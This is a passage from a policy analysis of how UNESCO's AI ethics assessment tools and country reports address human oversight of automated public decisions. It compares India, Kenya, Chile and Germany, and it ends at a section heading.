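Suppose a ministry of social affairs buys a program that ranks housing benefit claims by how likely they are to contain an error. The ministry pays the low-ranked claims at once and holds the others until a caseworker has checked them. It holds 400 claims a week, but its caseworkers can check only 300, starting with the highest-ranked. The other 100 stay in the queue, and new claims with higher scores go ahead of them each week. As a result, the caseworkers never reach the lowest-ranked quarter of the held claims, which are the least likely of them to contain an error. These families receive no money, although no official has refused their claims.

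The readiness assessment would reveal weaknesses in the law around this purchase. The national team would report whether the ministry needed special approval to buy the program, whether it has to inform claimants, and whether they have a remedy if the program harms them. If the country has no such rules, the roadmap could recommend them, which would help with the next purchase and perhaps with this one. But the team examines laws and strategies and may not know that the program exists, so a country could give good answers to every legal item in the table above while the families were still waiting.

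The first useful question in the ethical impact assessment is whether the ministry considered an option without AI (2.2.1). It could check a random sample of claims or take them in order of arrival, and neither method would leave the same families at the back of the queue every week. The team would also have to report whether the program is less accurate for some groups than for others (6.2.1.1.1). A caseworker who sees one file at a time would not see such a difference, for example a higher error rate for large families.

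Question 2.3.3 would probably not alert the ministry to the problem. The ministry would answer that it can always pay arrears, although the tenants' losses could well count as hard to remedy on the scale in UNESCO's annex. The ministry is more likely to notice this if it has consulted tenants, as UNESCO advises.

The result then depends on the answer to question 9.2.4. The supplier can truthfully report that caseworkers decide every claim the ministry holds. But the score already determines whether a family gets its money this week, and no human considers the case before that happens. UNESCO does not define "decision", so the answer depends on who fills in the form. If the ministry counts the hold as a decision, it must report that there is no meaningful human oversight before the decision takes effect. If it counts only the caseworker's later ruling, the program passes.

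The later questions help the families somewhat. If caseworkers cannot release a payment without completing a full check, the ministry has a problem under question 9.2.6, on overriding the system. The ministry must also state how long it will take to review a complaint. A family stuck in the queue could then complain and get a human decision, if it knows about the procedure and the ministry meets its time limit.

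Even a careful team would probably miss the queue. UNESCO does not ask how many cases each official handles, how much time each case gets, or whether officials are disadvantaged for disagreeing with the program. It mentions staff shortages only as an example of harm in the handling of appeals. The queue would not exist before the purchase, so the ministry could discover it only when it repeated the assessment, and only if it had recorded waiting times.

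Bad answers on the form would not in themselves stop the purchase. Whether they do depends on national law, and under paragraph 53 governments should adopt rules for carrying out such assessments. The most useful item in the readiness assessment for this case may therefore be 2.2.1.1.9, on whether the country's AI strategy requires an impact assessment before deployment. A government that answers "yes" has at least ensured that someone at the ministry will have to answer the harder questions in the impact assessment.

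### Criticism, defence and use up to 2026

Russia objected to the idea of the tools in 2021, before the questions existed. UNESCO acknowledges that buyers may know too little about a system to complete the ethical impact assessment, that the assessment's lists of impacts are not exhaustive, and that severity ratings depend on the "arbitrary judgement of project teams". It also calls the assessment a general methodology that each country has to adapt to its own circumstances and regulations.

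To address the first weakness, UNESCO advises officials to hold open discussions with the supplier. They have little alternative, but this makes the supplier a main source of evidence about its own product. UNESCO also suggests using bidders' answers as a criterion for awarding the contract, which gives bidders a reason to make their answers look good. Its suggestion to write ethical requirements into the contract offers better protection, because the ministry can then hold the supplier to what it promised.

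Saida Belouali, a professor of AI ethics who led Morocco's readiness assessment, has defended UNESCO's approach. According to IndiaAI's *UNESCO's AI ethics leveraging RAM for trustworthy AI and societal transformation*, she emphasises the need for mechanisms that turn principles into practical action, and regards the readiness assessment as a key tool for this. The assessment fits that description on privacy and public procurement, where its questions are specific, but on human oversight the national team has to supply most of the mechanism.

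UNESCO has continued to present the readiness assessment as one of its main tools. In a submission hosted by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, UNESCO mentioned the assessment first when answering a question about "challenges, bottlenecks, or failures" in using AI and data for science.

UNESCO has also kept extending the assessment to new countries. When it published the method, it planned to support more than 50 countries, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. In May 2026 its regional office in Almaty launched the assessment in Kazakhstan, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). The method still had the same name three years after publication, though UNESCO may have changed some of the questions.

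## What the country readiness reports say about human oversight, 2023–2026

Laotian Times' *Laos Develops National AI Strategy Guided by UNESCO Ethics Framework* (2026) reports that 77 countries were using UNESCO's assessment tools to shape their AI policies by late January 2026. That is about two in five of the 193 states that adopted the Recommendation, and well above the 50 or so that UNESCO planned to support when it published the readiness assessment. In mid-February, Tim Curtis, director of UNESCO's New Delhi office, said at the launch of India's report that UNESCO had conducted the assessment in more than 70 countries (Hindustan Times, *UNESCO report urges India to review AI risks, environmental impact*).

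Both figures probably include countries that have not finished their assessments. Kazakhstan began only in 2026. In Ukraine, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*, a national committee was still to guide the project and validate its main stages.

The number of published reports is smaller and less certain, partly because governments sometimes launch a report before the public can read it. Egypt's communications ministry launched one in 2025 while the text was "not yet public", according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*. By the end of May 2026, at least six countries had a report or its main findings on record: Chile, Namibia, Bangladesh, Laos, India and Cambodia. Bangladesh's is available as UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The true number is probably much higher. ILIA's *RAM Methodology*,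 a page of a regional AI index, counts 14 countries carrying out the assessment in Latin America alone, of which Chile was the first to finish.

### Governments as co-authors

A readiness report is partly a government's account of itself. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan implements global UNESCO standards for AI* lists five ministries on the country's national team, including finance and labour, along with the academy of sciences, the chamber of entrepreneurs, a university in Astana, an association of AI developers and an NGO called Technowomen. The ministries know which programs they have bought, which an outside consultant could not easily find out alone. But an official on the team who reported that human oversight had failed would have to say that colleagues approve a program's output without reading it.

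The reports also differ in depth. Laos took a year over its assessment. India took 18 months and held five regional consultations with more than 600 people from government, companies, universities and civil society, according to United Nations in India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI*. Even consultations this large mostly collect descriptions of laws, plans and worries. They do not measure how often caseworkers overrule the software. Whether a report endorses human oversight is therefore weak evidence of whether any official exercises it.

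### Eight reports compared

The table covers eight countries whose governments, UN partners or local press described the result, and it is based on those descriptions. They are much shorter than the reports, so a report may mention human oversight even if the description doesn't.

| Country and date | Findings or recommendations made public | What the government did or planned | Place of human oversight |
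|---|---|---|---|
| Chile (by May 2024) | Recommendations that led to a new AI policy and a bill | Introduced the bill in May 2024 | A legal duty in the bill |
| Kenya (by March 2025) | Results set out in the national AI strategy | Launched the strategy in March 2025 | A legal duty in a 2026 bill with no established link to the report |
| Egypt (2025) | None at the launch | Said to be tracking progress under its AI strategy | Impossible to check at the launch |
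| Cambodia (2025) | No final AI strategy, fragmented institutions | Was preparing a data protection law and AI ethics guidelines | An ethical aim at most, through the guidelines |
| Namibia (September 2025) | Gaps in policy and infrastructure | Was drafting a data protection bill | Not among the highlights |
| Laos (January 2026) | Uneven access, limited skills, gaps in research | Promised an AI strategy guided by the report | Not among the highlights |
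| India (February 2026) | Scattered rules, partly voluntary, and risks nobody has mapped | Said its AI programme could adjust | An open legal question |
| El Salvador (undated) | Strong legal structures, including data protection and cybersecurity laws | Presented the report with its national AI agency | Not among the highlights |

Most of these governments presented readiness in terms of strategies, skills and connectivity. When introducing their reports, they did not appear to mention life-and-death decisions, the subject of the best-known sentence in paragraph 36. This is roughly what one would expect, since the questionnaire has no item on who makes the final decision.

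Data protection law comes up more often than human oversight, and in practice it may matter more. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) mentions a data protection law still in preparation. In Windhoek Express' *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*, a speaker responding to Namibia's report listed a draft data protection bill among the country's first steps and called for a move "from assessment to implementation". Many countries have used data protection laws to give people a right to refuse, or to appeal against, a decision made entirely by a machine, so a report that speeds up such a law could help a rejected benefit claimant more than a paragraph praising human oversight.

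A data protection law may or may not give people the right to insist on a human decision, and UNESCO's questionnaire does not ask about that right. For example, Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* credits the country's data protection and cybersecurity laws with making it a regional leader on indicators of AI readiness. Those laws could earn the same credit whether or not they include the right.

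India, Kenya and Chile are the most useful countries to examine because they started from different legal positions. India had no general right to a human decision, while Kenya had introduced one several years before UNESCO's questionnaire existed. Chile had passed a law creating such a right, but it was not yet in force, and its parliament was debating an AI law that the government had linked to the country's readiness report.

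### India: cameras in use and a law still to review

India has put AI systems into daily public use without giving people much say when the systems make mistakes. One of the largest is Digi Yatra, which identifies air passengers by their faces. Private companies own about 75 percent of the shares in the foundation that runs it, so India's Right to Information Act does not cover the foundation, according to Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026). UNESCO's questionnaire asks whether people can use freedom of information law to learn how public bodies use AI. India could truthfully answer yes even though a passenger misidentified by the cameras would have no right under the act to the foundation's records.

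Examination halls are a harder case. By 2025, states such as Uttar Pradesh, Bihar and Karnataka had used cameras with AI software in school board exams and major competitive tests. The software tracks gestures, phone use and unusual eye movements, and alerts the proctor. Since the proctor decides what to do, a state education board can say that a human makes the final decision. But the alert has already directed his attention, and he has a room full of other candidates to supervise. If he removes a student who was only staring at the ceiling, she may have to wait for the next round of the test, and she cannot recover a place that has gone to someone else. Her removal is at least "difficult to reverse" in the sense of paragraph 26.

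SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group cited by Global Voices, argues that AI surveillance is growing while people lack information about oversight and data retention and have no way to contest a misidentification. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets people have their data corrected and file grievances, but it does not give them the right to refuse a fully automated decision or have a person reconsider it. A student could perhaps challenge a public exam board in court, but few would do so over a single test.

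Telecom Live's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India’s AI readiness* reports that UNESCO's team described India's rules as a still-evolving mix of general laws, sector standards and voluntary guidelines. People consulted for UNESCO's report supported the government's preference for principles over detailed regulation, but wanted a clearer review of the gaps. The report's main recommendations are therefore that the AI Safety Institute, part of the government's India AI Mission, should map AI risks across sectors and agree on a common classification of harms, perhaps with a repository of real incidents, and that the government should analyse how existing laws, including the data protection act, apply to AI. The United Nations in India lists "strengthening legal and ethical oversight" among the report's priorities.

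In that phrase, "oversight" most naturally means supervision of the industry by regulators and ethics bodies, which is public oversight in the sense of paragraph 35. It would not by itself give the student in the exam hall a way to contest her removal.

The proposed repository is also weak for this purpose because it would record an error only after somebody recognised and reported it. When a camera misreads a face or a proctor trusts a false alert, the person wrongly accused is often the only one who knows, and she has no reliable way to report it. Such failures would rarely reach the repository unless the government first created a way to contest them. The legal analysis is the more promising recommendation, because a lawyer comparing India's data protection act with Kenya's or the EU's would quickly find the missing right.

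The government responded warmly but committed to very little. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, called the report a "report card" on initiatives such as the India AI Mission and said it would help inform the government's work. He also said the mission was flexible enough to allow corrections along the way. He did not promise a law on automated decisions or set a date for the legal analysis.

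The ministry can make binding rules quickly when it wants to. Shortly before the launch, it had amended India's IT rules to require social media companies to remove unlawful material within three hours, down from 36. The shorter deadline makes it harder for a person to review each post before it is removed, so companies will probably rely more on software. The change did not come from the readiness report, and it works against the kind of human decision the Recommendation favours.

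UNESCO presented its findings at the AI Impact Summit, a large international meeting in New Delhi. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) cites critics who argued that the summit's outcomes could not replace enforceable regulation that prevents abuses and gives victims a remedy. A coalition of digital rights groups complained that the summit had not meaningfully taken up grassroots organisations' calls for transparency duties and independent oversight. These criticisms were of the summit, not the readiness report, but the report's recommendations have the same limitation because they propose studies rather than the duties the groups wanted.

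Even a careful study of the law would miss some uses of AI. UNDP's *AI For Justice* (2026) describes AI adoption in India's legal sector, including its courts, as often experimental or "shadow" use, which normally means that people use tools their institution has not approved. A clerk who pastes a case file into a chatbot to get a summary makes that decision alone, without procurement, an impact assessment or any other step at which an official might decide to cede control. The judge who reads the summary may not know that a machine wrote it.

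### Kenya: a right older than the report

Kenya already had the legal protection that India lacked when UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya* explains that the country's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a right to refuse decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, such as profiling, and that have legal effects or affect them significantly. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person, who can then ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that does not rest on automation alone.

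On paper, the Kenyan right is stronger than paragraph 26 of the Recommendation for most everyday purposes. Stopping a family's housing benefit has legal effects, so the right applies even if the agency could restore the money the following week. This test is close to the one Global Partners Digital wanted from UNESCO in 2021. The right is weakened by the word "solely", because if an official clicks "approve" on every score, the organisation can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that the right never arose. Routine approval of this kind is arguably less likely to satisfy the Recommendation's "final human determination".

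In its analysis of a new AI bill, the University of Nairobi (2026) names credit, job offers, health care and identification by police algorithms as areas in which AI has direct consequences for Kenyan citizens. The right covers decisions in all of these areas. To use it, the person affected has to know that a machine made the decision and has to complain, but a worker screened out by a recruitment program may hear nothing.

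Onunga points out in the *African Journal of Information and Communication* that the act offers important safeguards against harmful automated decisions, but that its drafters were thinking about personal data. They did not design it to deal with biased or opaque systems, gaps in accountability, or the monitoring of systems already in use. Finding such faults is a job for a public body, but Kenya currently has no regulatory oversight of AI, according to CMS.

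The ministry responsible for Kenya's AI strategy used UNESCO's readiness results as part of its diagnosis. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), launched in March 2025, devotes a table to those results. The tables that follow give Kenya's place in an index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, and list strengths, limitations, opportunities and challenges. The strategy's themes include digital infrastructure, data, research and talent, the areas that the readiness questionnaire covers in most detail. This is good evidence that officials read the assessment, but not that they drew anything from it about human oversight.

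Section 26 of Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026 would require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It would also require risk assessments before use, human rights impact assessments under the data protection act, and five years' storage of records about training data and performance. Section 25 would sort AI systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal, much as the EU's AI Act does. The high-risk class includes health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. The University of Nairobi calls the choice of sectors "the right picks for Kenya".

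The bill selects cases for oversight by sector, while paragraph 26 of the Recommendation selects them by what happens to the person if the decision is wrong. The bill would cover a program that ranks applications for a small farm subsidy, because agriculture is on its list, even though the ministry could correct a mistake the next season. A program that screens tenants for private landlords might not be covered, because housing is not on the list, even though an evicted family may never get its home back. The sector list is easier to enforce, because a supplier knows whether it sells to hospitals but may honestly disagree about what is reversible. That is a serious advantage in a country that has no AI regulator yet.

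The record-keeping rule covers training data and performance figures, which describe the model, but not the actions of human reviewers, which could reveal automation bias. To find out whether oversight works, an inspector would also need a record of what the reviewers did, especially how often they rejected the program's output and what happened to them when they did. A lender could keep complete files on its model for five years while its staff accepted every loan refusal the model recommended.

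The bill may not survive in this form. Kambua, writing for CIPESA, an African organisation that works on internet policy, calls it controversial and reports serious concerns about over-regulation and censorship. Kenya ranked only 93rd in the 2025 edition of the government readiness index, which she attributes to persistent weaknesses in infrastructure, implementation and institutional capacity. The government was preparing two further policies, on emerging technologies and on data governance, for July 2026. No known evidence connects the bill's oversight duty with UNESCO's report. The bill's four risk levels more plausibly reflect EU influence, and the existing right to a human decision did not come from the report, which UNESCO published only in 2023.

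### Chile: from readiness report to bill

Chile appears to have come closest to turning a readiness report into law, although it has no AI law yet. On 2 May 2024 the government presented an updated national AI policy and announced an AI bill at La Moneda, the presidential palace, with UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, present. Both the policy and the bill stemmed from the recommendations in Chile's readiness report, according to Digital Watch's *Chile introduces updated national AI policy and new AI legislation*. The government introduced the bill in Congress five days later.

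Chile already had public systems to which such a law could apply. The social development ministry, for example, had piloted Alerta Niñez, a tool that estimates which children are at risk of having their rights violated so that local offices can approach their families. The tool does not take children from their parents, but it influences which families the offices contact first and which they may never reach. Officials who visit see only the families near the top of the list.

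No single authority oversees such tools. Existing public bodies share the work according to their legal fields, as CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Chile* explains. People who design, develop or use an AI system can be criminally liable, and lawyers still debate how civil liability should apply, given that AI systems have no legal personality. As in the Recommendation, a person or company is therefore generally responsible for what an AI system does in Chile, but the claimant has to find out which one.

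Chile's new data protection law, No. 21,719, gives people the right to object to automated decisions that significantly affect them, and to ask for human intervention and a review. Kenyans have had this right since 2019. The Chilean law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. According to Carey's *Government submits bill postponing by one year the entry into force* (2026), the government asked the Senate on 1 September to postpone it by a year so that the new Personal Data Protection Agency would have time to establish itself. If Congress agrees, the law will take effect in December 2027.

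The AI bill would add duties for the people who build and use AI systems. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it distinguishes unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk, and its requirements include human oversight, risk management, transparency and incident reporting. The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill on 13 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Draft law on AI regulation* summarises that version as requiring AI systems to be designed to allow human control and monitoring.

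This goes further than the Recommendation. When UNESCO's experts revised their text in September 2020, they removed the oversight principle's only instruction to designers of AI systems. Chile's deputies included such an instruction in their bill. Under it, a supplier could not sell a ministry a program that nobody can interrupt and then defend the sale by saying the ministry had agreed to cede control. The bill still would not ensure that the person overseeing a system has time to intervene. A tool like Alerta Niñez could have a button for changing a family's score, but a local office with too few staff might never use it.

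The timing and the ceremony suggest that UNESCO's readiness report helped to get a bill onto the government's agenda. The compliance vendor Lawwwing also presents the bill as the culmination of a strategy that included the assessment. But a government that invites UNESCO's Director-General to the launch will naturally credit her organisation, so the ceremony is better evidence that the government wanted the connection than of what the report contributed.

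There are two reasons to doubt that the oversight duty itself came from the report. First, the text that went to the Senate merges the government's bill with a parliamentary one, according to CADE's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*. The parliamentary bill has the lower file number (15869 against 16821), so Congress probably received it first, and part of the law has a separate origin. Second, the duty may come from the European model. Designing high-risk systems so that people can control and monitor them is one of the best-known requirements of the EU's AI Act, and paragraph 36 of the Recommendation has no equivalent wording. If the drafters had worked mainly from UNESCO's principle, the bill would likely include its distinctive ideas, such as a final human determination for decisions that are hard to reverse.

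Other countries in the region have been moving the same way. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* describes Latin American regulation in its headline as following the EU's model. Peru adopted an AI law in 2023 and updated it in 2025. The law treats AI in recruitment and dismissal as high-risk, so employers need human oversight, records and algorithmic transparency. El Salvador enacted its AI law in 2025.

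In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill that includes human oversight among its principles (Chambers and Partners, *Artificial Intelligence 2025*, 2025), but the country ended 2025 without an AI law in force (MLex, *Consensus emerges on AI governance as Brazil closes the year*, 2025). Meanwhile, Article 20 of the general data protection law lets Brazilians request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing (Furtado, *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*). A 2025 resolution for Brazil's courts classifies their AI tools by risk and stresses human oversight (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, *Brazil AI Justice Atlas*).

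Duties of human oversight have spread through the region in countries at different stages of UNESCO's process. That makes it hard to attribute Chile's clause to the readiness report, though the report may well be why the government acted in 2024 and not later. Comparing the report's recommendations with the first draft of the bill would tell us more about the report's influence than launch speeches do.

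*Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025), by Centro de Políticas Públicas UC, the public policy centre of the Catholic University of Chile, criticises the design of Chile's AI bill. The paper supports human oversight as a goal and accepts that the bill is well intended, but objects that its drafters ignored how foundation models work. These are large general models, such as those behind chatbots, which other companies adapt for thousands of purposes. The centre argues that the resulting uncertainty would discourage investment in Chile without effectively protecting fundamental rights.

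The objection matters for oversight because a law that classifies systems by risk assumes that somebody knows what a system is for. The developer of a general model does not know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or to sort asylum claims, and the customer may be unable to add controls that the developer left out. The bill would have to divide the duty of oversight between them, or each could say that the other should have provided the controls. Paragraph 42 of the Recommendation divides it in principle by making each actor answerable according to its role.

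The bill was still in the Senate in September 2026. Under the version that Morrison Foerster describes, the Personal Data Protection Agency would enforce the law and fine violators, but the government now wants to delay the agency's start. The Senate could therefore approve a legal duty of human oversight before Chile has an agency ready to enforce it.

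## What governments report about their own implementation, 2022–2026

Governments prepare readiness reports with outside consultants, but they report to UNESCO on their own about how they have applied the Recommendation. The first round of these national implementation reports took place in 2025. It cannot show how many states have acted on human oversight, because none of the 44 questions UNESCO asked governments mentions it.

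### The first reporting round

UNESCO followed a slower timetable than the one in its Rules of Procedure, under which the first reports would have been due in 2023. In its April 2020 working document for the expert group, UNESCO expected to invite governments to report, generally every four years. Germany submitted its first report in February 2025, and the General Conference met in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, from 30 October to 13 November, four years after the Recommendation was adopted. If UNESCO keeps to a four-year interval, governments will next report around 2029.

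Governments report under a procedure that the Executive Board adopted in 2007 for instruments without their own monitoring body. The Board approves guidelines for the reports, which for the AI text took the form of a questionnaire. Governments fill it in, UNESCO's staff combine the replies into one consolidated report, and the Board examines that report before it goes to the General Conference. The Netherlands Commission for UNESCO writes in a brochure on the Recommendation that governments "need to report back to the global community". The public sees a government's replies only if the government or UNESCO publishes them. Germany published its answers together with the questions.

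The Samarkand session drew little attention to the subject. The Permanent Delegation of Germany to UNESCO's *Review of the 43rd UNESCO General Conference in Samarkand* (2025) covers the election of a new Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, the adoption of a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, and the entry of a pottery town in the Westerwald into UNESCO's network of Creative Cities. It does not mention any report on AI, although Germany had spent months preparing one. The delegation was writing for a German audience and chose German successes, so the omission does not show that the Conference skipped the item.

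It is unclear how many of the 194 member states replied, or which regions they were from. The figures that UNESCO publicised in 2026 concern its own assessments. According to *UNESCO giới thiệu ba công cụ mới về đạo đức AI*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper TG&VN, UNESCO presented an analysis of 55 countries' readiness reports at its AI ethics forum in Riyadh in September. UNESCO said that 77 countries were working with it on AI policy and skills, and that 58 were using the readiness assessment. The New Delhi office's February claim of more than 70 assessments therefore looks too high. The office probably counted every country that cooperated with UNESCO on AI in some way.

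Neither number can replace the missing one, because a country can undergo an assessment without ever reporting, and Germany reported but refused an assessment.

### Forty-four questions and ten principles

The questionnaire has six parts. In the first, UNESCO asks how the government has promoted the Recommendation, whether it has translated the text, and whether it has used UNESCO's assessment tools. The other five parts follow the dimensions of the readiness assessment, from law to infrastructure, and some questions are close copies. For example, UNESCO asks in both documents, in almost the same words, whether a government plans to implement the Recommendation through a national ethics commission or other measures. A government that has been through a readiness assessment therefore answers some of the same questions again, this time without a consultant.

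Since UNESCO built the questionnaire on those dimensions, the ten principles of the Recommendation get very uneven coverage:

| Principle | Nearest question in the 2025 questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | None |
| Safety and security | Only indirectly, in 2.9 on monitoring and redress for harm |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 3.1 to 3.3, on the digital gender gap, diversity among AI workers and data in the official languages |
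| Sustainability | 3.5, on AI's effect on the environment |
| Privacy and data protection | 2.4, on whether the country has a data protection law |
| Human oversight and determination | None |
| Transparency and explainability | 2.8, on a legal duty to tell people about AI that profiles them or makes decisions about them |
| Responsibility and accountability | 2.9, and 2.10 on liability for harm caused by AI |
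| Awareness and literacy | 4.7, on courses for the general public |
| Multi-stakeholder governance | 1.4, on an ethics commission or other measures |

The questionnaire has no question on proportionality or human oversight, the two principles that contain the rules on life-and-death decisions (paragraphs 26 and 36). It also leaves out health care, including the rule that humans always take the final decision on treatment, and the passages on judges and the police. UNESCO can use the answers to count how many governments have a data protection law or a duty to inform people about AI decisions, but not to calculate a comparable share for human oversight.

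A government could still raise human oversight unprompted, most easily under question 2.3, on binding laws that mention AI. But a count of the governments that did so would measure which officials thought to mention it, and a ministry with strict rules might well leave them out because nobody had asked.

The answers on privacy are a poor substitute, because India and Kenya can both truthfully answer "yes" to question 2.4 on UNESCO's form, although only Kenya's act lets people contest a fully automated decision. UNESCO could have distinguished the two with one further question, on whether the law lets people refuse or contest a decision made entirely by a machine.

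Question 2.10 requires governments to report whether a liability regime exists for harm caused by AI. This improves on UNESCO's earlier readiness assessment, which covered redress but barely covered who owes it. The question comes close to paragraph 35, on attributing responsibility, but does not cover whether any human takes part in the decision.

### Germany's report

Germany's federal government and its sixteen states agreed on the answers after consulting experts, and the national commission for UNESCO coordinated the work. The answers are careful and in places frank. For example, Germany admits that there is too little data in Frisian and Sorbian to train AI systems for comprehensive use in those languages.

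Germany's longest answer in the first part covers publicity and lists about two dozen workshops, seminars and conferences, with dates and often the number of participants. One of them, a presentation to a Bundestag committee in September 2022, fell within the year that UNESCO's Constitution allows for submitting a recommendation to the competent authorities. In a two-sentence answer on monitoring, redress and remedies for people harmed by AI, Germany says that the EU's AI Act includes such mechanisms and that civil and liability law continue to apply, but does not explain what a harmed person should do first.

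Germany reported a good deal but did not mention human oversight in its answers, though several of the laws it cites contain rules on it. The table lists these laws along with two measures that are not laws. The descriptions of the laws' requirements come from the laws themselves, since Germany mostly just names them.

| Measure that Germany reported | Status | Date | Bearing on human decisions |
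|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Law in force | 2016, applied from 2018 | Restricts decisions based solely on automated processing |
| Works Constitution Act | Law in force | AI provisions from 2021, before the Recommendation | Employers must inform works councils when they plan to use AI |
| Road Traffic Act | Law in force | Rules on driverless vehicles from 2021, before the Recommendation | A person must be able to deactivate a driverless vehicle while it operates |
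| EU AI Act | Law in force, applying in stages | 2024 | Requires human oversight of high-risk systems |
| National AI strategy | Strategy | 2018, updated 2020 | None reported |
| Responsible AI Assessment | Voluntary method for development projects | After 2021 | None reported beyond a general search for risks |

The most interesting omission is the Road Traffic Act. Under it, a natural person provides "technical supervision" for a driverless vehicle and can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre. COMEST wanted such an off switch in 2017, but the Recommendation never explicitly required one. The act also allows for cases where the vehicle has to react to an imminent collision by itself. This makes it a good example for discussing what "as a rule" means in paragraph 36, and how far a supervisor in a control room can be said to make the final determination. Germany mentioned the act in its answer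 on binding rules, but only to explain that it regulates an important use of AI without containing the term.

Germany's answers include only one number that bears on people's ability to check a machine. In a survey of residents aged 12 to 99, 48 percent were confident in 2023 that they could identify the risks themselves when using AI systems, up from 27 percent in 2021. The survey measured confidence, and automation bias often affects people who believe they are checking carefully, so the rise could be good or bad. Germany also described data labs in every federal ministry and data literacy workshops for officials. It did not report whether anyone teaches officials when to reject a program's recommendation.

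Some of the "yes" answers are weaker than they first appear. Germany cited two articles of the AI Act when asked about a duty to inform people when AI systems in public services profile them or decide about them. The first, Article 50, requires developers to make sure that people know when they are talking to a machine. It would cover a benefit office's chatbot but not a program that scores claims in the background. The second, Article 26(11), is the relevant one. It requires organisations to inform people about high-risk systems that make decisions about them or help to make them, so the duty still applies when an official signs the result. The article exempts law enforcement, for which Germany referred UNESCO to a separate EU directive. Neither article applied yet in February 2025, although the act had come into force the previous August. A count of governments with such a legal duty would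 therefore have included Germany before the duty bound any German agency.

Such reports also go out of date. Germany wrote that negotiations on an EU directive on AI liability were continuing, but in the same month the European Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. Because reporting follows a four-year cycle, Germany does not have to correct its answer until 2029.

Germany's list of the federal bodies that have promoted the Recommendation or been informed of it has fourteen entries, including the Chancellery and the Office of the Federal President. The defence ministry is missing. Its absence is consistent with the narrow reading of the Recommendation, under which weapons lie outside UNESCO's mandate, but it is weak evidence for that reading. The finance and housing ministries are missing too, and that doesn't imply that the Recommendation has no bearing on taxes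 or rents.

### What other governments described

The national commissions of Germany, Korea and Slovenia organised an online seminar in February 2024 at which five countries described their work. The countries were presenting to colleagues, not answering UNESCO's questionnaire, and Germany's formal report came a year later. According to *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, published by iMOVE, a German agency for vocational training, the presentations still show what national commissions considered good practice.

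| Country | What its commission presented | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | An advisory board of experts from different disciplines | Advice |
| Rwanda | A workshop for public bodies and companies | Awareness |
| Bahrain | AI ethics guidelines for teachers and pupils | Guidelines |
| Philippines | Round tables to prepare the readiness assessment | Preparation |
| Colombia | An AI strategy that takes up the Recommendation | Strategy |

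None of the five was a law in force, and the account does not mention human oversight in connection with any of them. Bahrain's guidelines probably came closest to affecting a decision about a person, since teachers may use AI to mark work or detect cheating. The account does not record whether the guidelines instruct teachers to reach their own judgment before accusing a pupil.

The choice of speakers explains some of this. A national commission for UNESCO typically works with schools, universities and cultural institutions, and it presents its own work. Austria, like Germany, was then subject to EU data protection law, which limits automated decisions, but a justice ministry would have had to describe it. The seminar is therefore weak evidence that these countries lacked legal protection, but better evidence that the people responsible for promoting the Recommendation did not see such laws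 as part of their subject.

In its presentation, Colombia made the most direct claim of influence, that its government had already integrated the Recommendation into its national strategies and policies. A strategy can change what ministries buy and whom they train, but a person who has lost a benefit cannot rely on it in court. UNESCO also groups laws with policies in its review of 2024, where it counts 60 member states that it helped to integrate the Recommendation's principles "into national legislation and policies". It would be more useful to know how many of them changed a law, and whether any of those laws concerned human decisions.

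### Checking the answers

UNESCO's staff collate what governments send them, and the Executive Board, which consists of governments, examines the result. Nobody in the reporting procedure inspects a ministry or interviews the people an AI system has affected. UNESCO could compare an answer with the text of the law it cites, which would have caught Germany's reference to Article 50.

The UN Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of management and administration* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. The unit, which inspects organisations across the UN system, found that UNESCO has no centralised system for tracking its governing bodies' decisions, and that this weakens accountability and limits those bodies' ability to monitor. It also criticised the Executive Board's outdated working methods. These findings concern UNESCO as a whole, but an organisation that has trouble following up its own decisions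 is unlikely to notice that a government promised a law in 2025 and had not passed it by 2029.

Self-reports are reasonably good evidence that a law exists. Germany's citations are specific enough for any reader to check, and a government that invented a statute would embarrass itself. Self-reports are poor evidence of what happens to claimants, however, because a government can truthfully report a right to a human decision without knowing how many people have used it or how often a second official reached a different result. UNESCO does not ask for either figure, and many governments probably do not collect them.

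Missing replies make any percentage harder to interpret. Governments with nothing to show have the least reason to answer, so a percentage based only on those that replied would probably be too high. Counting missing replies as "no" would make it too low, because an understaffed ministry may skip the form even though its country's courts enforce a strict rule against automated decisions.

EU membership also distorts comparisons between regions. Germany's answers about data protection, informing the public and redress relied largely on EU law, and the other 26 member states could have given the same answers. One legislature would then account for positive replies from 27 countries, about one in seven UNESCO members, and Europe would look far ahead of regions where each parliament has to pass its own laws.

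UNESCO could test how reliable the replies are for the 55 countries whose readiness reports it has analysed, by comparing what the national team found with what the government later wrote on its own in answer to nearly the same question. If, for example, a consultant found no remedy for harm caused by AI and the ministry reported one a year later, either the law changed or one of them was wrong.

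### Whether the Recommendation caused any of it

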